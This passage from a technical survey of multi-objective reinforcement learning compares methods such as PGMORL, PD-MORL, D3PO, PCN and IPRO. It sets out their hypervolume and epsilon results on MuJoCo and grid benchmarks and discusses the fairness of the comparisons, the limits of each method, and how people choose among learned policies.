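| HalfCheetah-v2 | speed, energy | 5.77 million | 5.75 million | 440 | 3,810 |
| Hopper-v2 | speed, height | 20.2 million | 20.3 million | 5,000 | 27,300 |
| Swimmer-v2 | speed, energy | 25,700 | 24,200 | 9.9 | 56.4 |
| Ant-v2 | speed in two directions | 6.35 million | 6.28 million | 3,700 | 19,700 |
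| Walker2d-v2 | speed, energy | 4.82 million | 4.44 million | 400 | 12,800 |
| Humanoid-v2 | speed, energy | 46.4 million | 46.5 million | 1,900 | 38,200 |
| Hopper-v3 | speed, height, energy | 37.4 billion | 36.4 billion | 30 | 580 |

PGMORL's large and consistent advantage is in density. The differences in hypervolume are mostly small, and the original table gives no standard deviations. In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2024) later reran PGMORL and MOEA/D on Walker2d and got hypervolumes of 4.85 ± 0.56 million and 4.61 ± 0.55 million, respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs.

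One of the five methods used the same population and archive as PGMORL but chose its training tasks at random, so comparing the two is a good test of the prediction model. On Walker2d, prediction raised hypervolume from 4.11 to 4.82 million. The gain was larger on Humanoid, from 32.1 to 46.4 million, but only about 1 percent on HalfCheetah.

PGMORL failed to reach one corner of the Walker2d front, where the robot moves fastest and uses the most energy, although MOEA/D reached it. A policy has to train for a long time with little improvement before it can get there. PGMORL bases its predictions on past training, so during this period it predicts little gain and trains other policies instead. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since waiting for one corner to improve takes effort away from the rest of the front.

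### Can one network replace the population?

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) uses a single weight-conditioned network for continuous actions. It trains the network with TD3, which can reuse old experience, whereas PPO discards data after each update. The training loss also penalizes the angle between the weighting and the estimated return vector. Because the two don't align on every front, the algorithm first trains on a few key weightings and uses the results to adjust the angles.

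*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents PSL-MORL, which uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters. Given a weighting, the hypernetwork generates policy parameters, which the algorithm mixes with a shared set of parameters. Each weighting gets its own policy network, but the user stores only one hypernetwork and the shared parameters. The table shows average hypervolumes over six runs.

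| Problem | PGMORL | PD-MORL | PSL-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4.82 million | 5.41 million | 5.36 million |
| HalfCheetah | 5.77 million | 5.89 million | 5.92 million |
| Ant | 6.35 million | 7.48 million | 8.63 million |
| Swimmer | 25,700 | 32,100 | 32,200 |
| Hopper, two objectives | 20.2 million | 18.8 million | 19.5 million |

Both newer methods beat PGMORL on four of the five problems. PD-MORL is also much smaller, with 340,000 parameters for Walker2d against 2.8 million for PGMORL's 263 policies. PD-MORL did worse on Hopper, which Basaklar and colleagues blame on the preliminary training. The run at equal weights returned (1227, 1310), and each of the runs at the two extremes dominated it, so the adjusted angles were misleading.

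These comparisons did not use equal budgets. Basaklar and colleagues took PGMORL's results from the 2020 paper, while PD-MORL trained for ten million steps plus the preliminary runs. Liu and colleagues' figures for PGMORL and PD-MORL are also identical to the published ones. Both newer methods use TD3, so part of their advantage may come from a better learning algorithm rather than from the number of networks.

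PSL-MORL's results do not settle whether separate parameters help. It clearly beat PD-MORL on Ant but scored about the same on three other problems. The hypernetwork also depended on the shared parameters. Without them, hypervolume on Walker2d fell from 5.36 million to 1.47 million.

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) later gave every method the same budget of five million steps on the continuous-control problems. They point out that the original PGMORL paper did not count steps from all of its parallel processes, so it used six to eight times as many steps as it reported. Their own method, D3PO, trains one weight-conditioned network with PPO, the same algorithm PGMORL uses to train its many networks.

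D3PO applies the objective weights later than PGMORL does. PPO limits each update by ignoring any incentive to move an action's probability further once it has changed enough. PGMORL combines the objectives before applying this limit, while D3PO applies it to each objective separately. Suppose an action helps speed but wastes energy, and its probability has already risen to the limit. In D3PO, the speed objective can no longer raise the probability, but the energy objective can still lower it. If the objectives were combined first and speed had the larger effect, the energy signal would be lost. D3PO also penalizes the network if different weightings don't lead to suitably different behaviour.

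| Problem | PGMORL | C-MORL | D3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two objectives | 120,000 ± 9,000 | 118,000 ± 5,000 | 135,000 ± 8,000 |
| Ant, two objectives | 35,000 ± 8,000 | 59,000 ± 2,000 | 288,000 ± 3,000 |
| Humanoid, two objectives | 0 | 208,000 ± 9,000 | 403,000 ± 5,000 |

C-MORL is a newer method that also trains many policies. These hypervolumes come from updated versions of the problems, so they can't be compared with the earlier figures. D3PO also had the highest hypervolume on a building-control problem with nine objectives, where PGMORL did not finish within five days.

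This is good evidence that one network can learn faster than a population. Xu and colleagues' case for separate families is hard to maintain, at least when training steps are scarce. But five million steps is very little for PGMORL, which has to divide them among its policies, and the result doesn't show which approach would do better with many more. The result also depends on the details of D3PO. On Humanoid, removing either of its two changes left the network with a single point instead of a front. Several competing methods also produced only a single point and so received a sparsity of zero, which would normally be a perfect score.

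### Improving methods with several policies

Hu and Luo's PA2D-MORL also keeps several policies but drops the prediction model. It calculates a training direction that improves all objectives at once, which is the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If the gradients for two objectives are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the direction is (0.4, 0.8), which improves both objectives at the same rate. If the shortest average is zero, no small change can improve every objective, and the policy may already be on the front.

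PA2D-MORL chooses which policies to train by dividing the space of returns into sectors and picking at random from the best few policies in each. This keeps some training in regions that selection based on a prediction model might neglect. Later in training, it also targets the widest gaps in the front and its two ends.

Hu and Luo ran each method six times, with eight policies in parallel. PA2D-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all seven MuJoCo problems, though it was level with PGMORL on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d it reached 5.74 ± 0.12 million, against 4.85 ± 0.56 million for PGMORL, so its results also varied less.

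PA2D-MORL had a smaller advantage over PGMORL when another group tested it. In *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Che and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of PA2D-MORL because Hu and Luo had not released their code. With equal steps and three runs each, it beat PGMORL on five of six problems, mostly by small margins, and lost on the three-objective Hopper. They left out Humanoid because the robot kept falling over with both methods.

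Zhao and colleagues' method, MPFT, works without a population. It first trains one policy for each objective alone, which gives the ends of the front. From each end, it trains the policy to improve the other objectives and then to improve all of them, saving policies as it moves along the front. Finally, it trains a new policy in the widest gap and explores outwards from there.

With PPO as the learner, MPFT beat PGMORL on four of the same six problems, using 26 to 42 percent as many steps. On Walker2d, its hypervolume was 13.7 ± 0.3 million after 17.6 million steps, compared with 11.1 ± 2.5 million for PGMORL after 41.9 million steps. These are again different versions of the problems.

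Changing the learner mattered far more. On Ant, MPFT reached 0.43 million with PPO, less than PGMORL's 0.68 million, but it reached 7.14 million in fewer steps with TD7, a successor to TD3. On Humanoid, the TD7 version succeeded, while all the PPO versions fell over. Differences this large between learners make it difficult to attribute PD-MORL's lead over PGMORL to its use of a single network.

### Faster training on GPUs

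PGMORL's experiments ran without a GPU, on cloud machines with 96 virtual processors, according to its code repository, mit-gfx's *PG-MORL*. Single-objective methods have since become much faster by simulating thousands of robots at once on a GPU. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) brings this approach to multi-objective learning with a set of benchmark problems and a new algorithm, MORLAX, which trains two hypernetworks, one for policies and one for critics. MORLAX runs each weighting in many simulations at once, which makes the updates less noisy, and always uses the extreme weightings in some simulations so that training also covers the ends of the front.

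Janwani and colleagues compared MORLAX on five MuJoCo problems with HYPER-MORL, an earlier hypernetwork method that runs on CPUs, and AMOR, a weight-conditioned network that uses a GPU. All three ran on the same desktop computer. MORLAX reached the highest hypervolume on every problem. Janwani and colleagues measured speed as the time each method took to reach the lowest of the three final hypervolumes. MORLAX was 26 to 271 times as fast as HYPER-MORL and up to 19 times as fast as AMOR, though AMOR was faster on HalfCheetah.

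The factor of 271 comes from Humanoid, where HYPER-MORL finished at 0.74 million. MORLAX passed that level in 92 seconds but took 31 minutes to reach its own best of 5.45 million. The comparison did not include PGMORL.

Janwani and colleagues also trained MORLAX on a detailed simulation of BRUCE, a humanoid robot with 16 powered joints. The six objectives were following the commanded motion of the body, following the planned joint movements, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took about two hours and 11 minutes. AMOR needed five days for seven objectives, but on a different robot and task. They compared MORLAX's policies across the front and found that the robot walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms. They have not yet tested these policies on the physical robot.

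## Pareto Conditioned Networks: asking one network for a chosen return

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) introduces a network that takes the desired return vector as input. With a Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), a user can ask for the treasure worth 50 in 14 moves, and the network chooses actions to get it. With a weight-conditioned network, the user enters weights and finds out afterwards what returns they lead to. PCN assumes only that more of each objective is better. It never computes a weighted sum, so it can reach concave regions of the front, and unlike Pareto Q-learning it can handle states such as images.

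The network takes the current state, the return vector the agent still has to collect and the number of steps left. For each action, it outputs a confidence score that the action will lead to that return in that many steps. The network is trained as a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given a state, a return and a number of steps from a past episode.

This approach comes from single-objective work on return-conditioned learning, including a 2019 paper by Kumar, Peng and Levine. In Q-learning, the training target depends on the network's own estimates, so it moves as the network changes, which can make training unstable. In return-conditioned learning, the target is a recorded action, which stays the same. Poor episodes are useful too, because they show how to obtain a low return.

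### The training loop

PCN begins with a few episodes of random actions. Once an episode is over, the algorithm knows what return followed each action and can turn every step into a labelled example. Suppose the submarine in Deep Sea Treasure moves right, down and down again, and reaches the treasure worth 2. The rewards are (0, −1), (0, −1) and (2, −1), which give three examples:

| State | Return still to come | Steps left | Label |
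|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, −3) | 3 | right |
| One square right | (2, −2) | 2 | down |
| One square right, one down | (2, −1) | 1 | down |

A network trained on these examples can at best repeat what the agent has already done. To make progress, the algorithm asks for slightly more:

1. Pick a non-dominated return at random from the stored episodes, along with the length of its episode.
2. Choose one objective and raise its target by a random amount, at most the standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns.
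3. Run an episode with this target. After each step, subtract the reward from the target and reduce the number of steps left by one, but never below one.
4. Store the new episode, and retrain the network after a set number of episodes.

For example, suppose the non-dominated returns so far are (1, −1), (2, −3) and (8, −8). The standard deviation of the treasure values is about 3.1, so the algorithm might pick (2, −3) and raise the treasure by 1, which makes the target (3, −3) in three steps. No policy can achieve this, because the treasure worth 3 takes five moves. But a network that generalizes well may head for that treasure, and the episode would then add (3, −5) to the stored returns. During training, PCN samples actions according to the network's confidence in them, which adds some exploration. After training, it always takes the action with the highest confidence.

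PCN stores a limited number of episodes. To choose which to discard, it scores each one by its negative distance from the nearest non-dominated return, so episodes on the current front score 0. Keeping only the non-dominated episodes would be risky early on, when there may be just a few and the agent would keep collecting near-copies of them. PCN also measures crowding by adding up the gap between an episode's two neighbours on each objective. If this sum is 0.2 or less, PCN subtracts a small penalty from the score and doubles the result. An episode at distance 0.3 scores −0.3 in a sparse region and slightly less than −0.6 in a crowded one. The penalty also lowers the score of duplicates on the front, which would otherwise stay at 0.

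### Results, and a better measure than hypervolume

Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two methods that also try to learn the whole Pareto front. The Radial Algorithm (RA) trains a fixed number of separate policies, weighting the objectives' gradients differently for each one. MONES learns a probability distribution over policy parameters, and each sample from it is a different policy. Its drawback is that the user has to run a sampled policy to find out what return that policy gives.

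Besides hypervolume, they reported the epsilon indicator, which is the largest distance from a point on the true front to the nearest point in the learned set. The distance between two points is their difference on the objective where they differ most. Lower is better, and 0 means the learned set contains the whole front. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Problem | Measure | PCN | MONES | RA |
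|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 ± 19 | 17,385 ± 6,521 | 22,437 ± 49 |
| | Epsilon | 0.039 ± 0.087 | 0.687 ± 0.222 | 0.667 ± 0.000 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 ± 0.7 | 123.8 ± 23.0 | 123.9 ± 0.3 |
| | Epsilon | 0.271 ± 0.087 | 1.596 ± 0.889 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 ± 6.3 | 429.1 ± 27.5 | 466.0 ± 31.2 |
| | Epsilon | 0.247 ± 0.172 | 0.660 ± 0.200 | 0.408 ± 0.039 |

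On Deep Sea Treasure, hypervolume is again misleading. RA found only the two ends of the front, yet its hypervolume was within 2 percent of PCN's, because the treasure worth 124 accounts for almost all of the area.

The epsilon indicator is 0.667 for RA and 0.039 for PCN. RA's score comes from the treasure worth 24, which takes 13 moves. The nearest point RA found is the treasure worth 1, which takes one move, so the gap is 12 moves on an objective that spans 18. PCN's averages on both measures are consistent with four perfect runs and one that missed only the treasure worth 74.

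The indicator is flawed because it counts differences in the user's favour as well as shortfalls. The treasure worth 1, for example, is far from the treasure worth 24 mainly because it is quicker to reach. If only shortfalls counted, RA would score about 0.28 and PCN about 0.02, so the conclusion would be the same.

In Minecart, the agent drives a cart to collect two kinds of ore while saving fuel. Most of PCN's policies fill the cart to capacity with different mixtures of the two ores. The other methods found only a few of these mixtures and used more fuel. Crossroad is a traffic-light problem with image-like states, in which the agent trades the number of cars that get through against their waiting time. PCN's policies dominated the others except for the policy of never switching the lights, which all three methods found.

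To test larger numbers of objectives, Reymond and colleagues built Walkroom, a grid with one dimension per objective. Each move subtracts one point from the objective for the direction of travel, and the episode ends when the agent reaches an uneven border. They generated rooms with two to nine objectives and ran each method 20 times on every version.

With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on the epsilon indicator. Reymond and colleagues think PCN missed a few points, and a single missing point can determine the score on this measure. PCN generally did better on hypervolume and average distance, so it probably covered the rest of the front more closely. With more than four objectives, MONES did significantly worse than PCN. RA needs exponentially more policies as objectives are added, and it required too much computation to run beyond five objectives.

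These results show that PCN can cover concave fronts and handle many objectives, but not how it compares with weight-conditioned networks, which Reymond and colleagues left out because those methods make different assumptions. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) later applied PCN to choosing epidemic control measures.

### Limits, and the problem of lucky episodes

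The original network needs a separate output for each action, so it can't control robot motors directly. *Pareto Conditioned Networks in Continuous Action Spaces* (Slavinskas, 2024) replaces these outputs with one that gives the action itself, changing the task from classification to regression. This also required a new way to explore, because the network no longer produces confidences to sample actions from.

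PCN is also not guaranteed to find the Pareto front. It depends on the network to generalize from the returns it was trained on to slightly better ones, and if this fails in some region, the algorithm cannot detect that it has missed solutions there.

Random outcomes cause a more basic problem, because PCN labels an action as the right one for whatever return followed it, even if that return was due to luck. Suppose action A returns (10, 10) one time in ten and (0, 0) otherwise, while action B always returns (6, 6). A's average return is (1, 1), but every stored episode that returned (10, 10) began with A, so the network chooses A when the user asks for (10, 10).

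The rest of the training loop makes this worse. The lucky return of (10, 10) dominates (6, 6), so B drops off the apparent front. A's failed episodes are farther from (10, 10) than B's episodes, so the algorithm discards them first, unless crowding changes the order, and loses the evidence that A usually fails. The algorithm may then set the next target higher than (10, 10).

This argument follows from how the algorithm works, but there is little experimental evidence for it. Röpke and colleagues describe PCN as designed for deterministic environments, and they also ran it on a random version of Minecart. It did worse there than two methods that use weighted sums, but about as well as one version of their own algorithm, which they designed to handle randomness, so the result doesn't show that lucky episodes caused PCN's weaker performance. Running each target many times and using the average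 return as the label might help, but it would take far more episodes.

### IPRO: one policy at a time, with a guarantee

Röpke and colleagues' own algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), searches for the front one policy at a time and evaluates each policy by its average return. It keeps track of where undiscovered points could still be.

Suppose the front consists of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). IPRO first maximizes each objective separately, which gives the two outer points. Any other point on the front must lie in the box between (0, 0) and (10, 10). The search then takes three rounds:

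1. IPRO asks a single-policy learner for a policy that beats (0, 0) on both objectives, and the learner returns (4, 4). Everything below this point is dominated and everything above it is impossible. Two rectangles remain, one from (4, 0) to (10, 4) and the other from (0, 4) to (4, 10).
2. IPRO asks for a policy that beats (4, 0) on both objectives. The learner finds none, which rules out the first rectangle.
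3. IPRO asks for a policy that beats (0, 4) on both objectives. The learner again finds none, and the search is over.

The upper corners of the remaining rectangles also limit how far any missing point can be from the nearest known one. In this example the limit is 10 at the start, 4 after the first round and 0 at the end. Users can therefore stop early and know how good their set is, which they can't do with PCN.

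The number of rounds has a limit too. Suppose the user accepts an error of τ, and let k_j be the range of objective j divided by τ and rounded up. To get the limit, multiply the k_j of all the objectives together, then subtract the product of the same numbers after reducing each by one. With a range of 10 on each objective and a tolerance of 1, every k_j is 10, so the limit is 10² − 9² = 19 rounds for two objectives but 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 for four. Each round involves training a policy, so the guarantee is of little practical use when there are many objectives.

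These proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the learner finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. If policies may randomize and the problem is finite and fully known, exact methods can do this in polynomial time. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to do so. A search may fail only because training went badly, in which case IPRO would wrongly rule out part of the front. IPRO corrects its records if a later policy contradicts an earlier result, but it can't detect an error that no later policy contradicts.

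With no tolerance, IPRO approaches the exact front in the limit and may never finish. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, shows that this requires two further assumptions. The algorithm must eventually return to every region where a large gap remains, and each visit must have a real chance of making substantial progress. Without the second assumption, the learner could keep finding slightly better policies forever and never reach the front. Röpke also notes that choosing regions by their potential gain in hypervolume may break the first assumption. IPRO's practical version chooses regions this way, so it would need an extra rule that sometimes forces it to choose other regions.

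In the experiments, the learner maximizes a variant of the Chebyshev score. This score is the smallest margin by which a policy exceeds the requested point on any objective, plus a small multiple of the sum of the margins. Each objective is scaled by its range. The policy also receives the rewards collected so far as an input.

### How IPRO compares with the other methods

Röpke and colleagues combined IPRO with three standard learners and compared the results with PCN and two methods that rely on weighted sums, envelope Q-learning and the newer GPI-LS. Two of the learners, PPO and A2C, train a policy directly, while the third, DQN, is a neural-network version of Q-learning. The table shows the epsilon indicator over five runs. Its values are in raw reward units, so they can't be compared across problems or with those from the original PCN experiments.

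| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 1.22 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.54 ± 0.11 | 2.84 ± 0.39 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.11 ± 0.01 | 15.02 ± 1.42 |
| PCN | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.67 ± 0.20 | 18.95 ± 1.76 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 ± 2.7 | 0.42 ± 0.00 | 8.50 ± 0.12 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 ± 46.8 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 11.41 ± 0.62 |

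The weighted-sum methods did worst on Deep Sea Treasure, as expected from its concave front, and best on Minecart, whose designers intended a convex front. PCN found the whole Deep Sea Treasure front in every run. It needed fewer samples than IPRO because it learns many policies at once.

PCN's worst result came on MO-Reacher, where the agent has to stay close to four balls arranged in a circle. The problem is deterministic and its front is mostly convex, so lucky episodes and concave regions don't explain the failure. Röpke and colleagues give no reason for it. MO-Reacher has four objectives, and PCN's result there is less encouraging than its results on Walkroom.

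IPRO with A2C was the most consistent method, with the best result on MO-Reacher and no bad result elsewhere. But the choice of learner matters a lot, since IPRO with DQN was the worst of all on Minecart. The DQN version chooses actions using the rewards collected so far in the current episode instead of their average, which the theory calls for, so luck can still lead to poor choices.

The comparison also favored IPRO somewhat. Röpke and colleagues supplied the corners of the search box in advance, reasoning that ordinary reinforcement learning could find them, and left IPRO's pre-training out of the learning curves. IPRO's main advantage is that it makes fewer assumptions about the problem, but it needs more training.

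### Choosing a policy from the set

Once an algorithm has learned a set of policies, someone has to pick one. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) point out in *TREX* that people typically do this by comparing returns. But two policies with similar returns can behave very differently.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Deep Sea Treasure that has treasures on both sides of the submarine. Two neighbouring points on the front may require the submarine to go in opposite directions. If one side were hostile territory, this difference would be crucial, but the returns would not show it.

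To find such cases automatically, Mone and colleagues recorded 50 episodes from each policy and trained a network to summarize the sequences of states and actions as three numbers. They then computed two scores that are close to 1 when policies with similar returns also have similar summaries. The scores were about 0.5 on the two-sided map and about 1 on a map where returns and routes change together.

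Mone and colleagues also tested simulated robots, with 80 policies for HalfCheetah and 160 for Hopper. The average scores were 0.99 for HalfCheetah and about 0.95 for Hopper, so similar returns usually meant similar behaviour. But there were some exceptions. Two neighbouring Hopper policies had similar returns, yet one lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. The difference was clear in videos of the robot. On HalfCheetah, even the pair they singled out for inspection was hard to tell apart by eye.

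The robot policies came from a single training run of a weighted-sum method, so it is unclear how often this happens with PCN or IPRO. PCN users may be especially likely to encounter it, because they specify only a return and a number of steps. If two kinds of behaviour lead to similar returns, a small change in the request could switch the agent from one to the other without warning.

Mone and colleagues' method can flag pairs of policies for inspection, but people still have to decide whether the difference matters. If it does, the problem may need another objective. TREX looks for the behaviour behind a particular trade-off. It divides episodes into short segments, groups similar ones, and retrains a policy without one group. If the new policy does better on one objective and worse on another, the missing behaviour probably helped the original policy balance the two.
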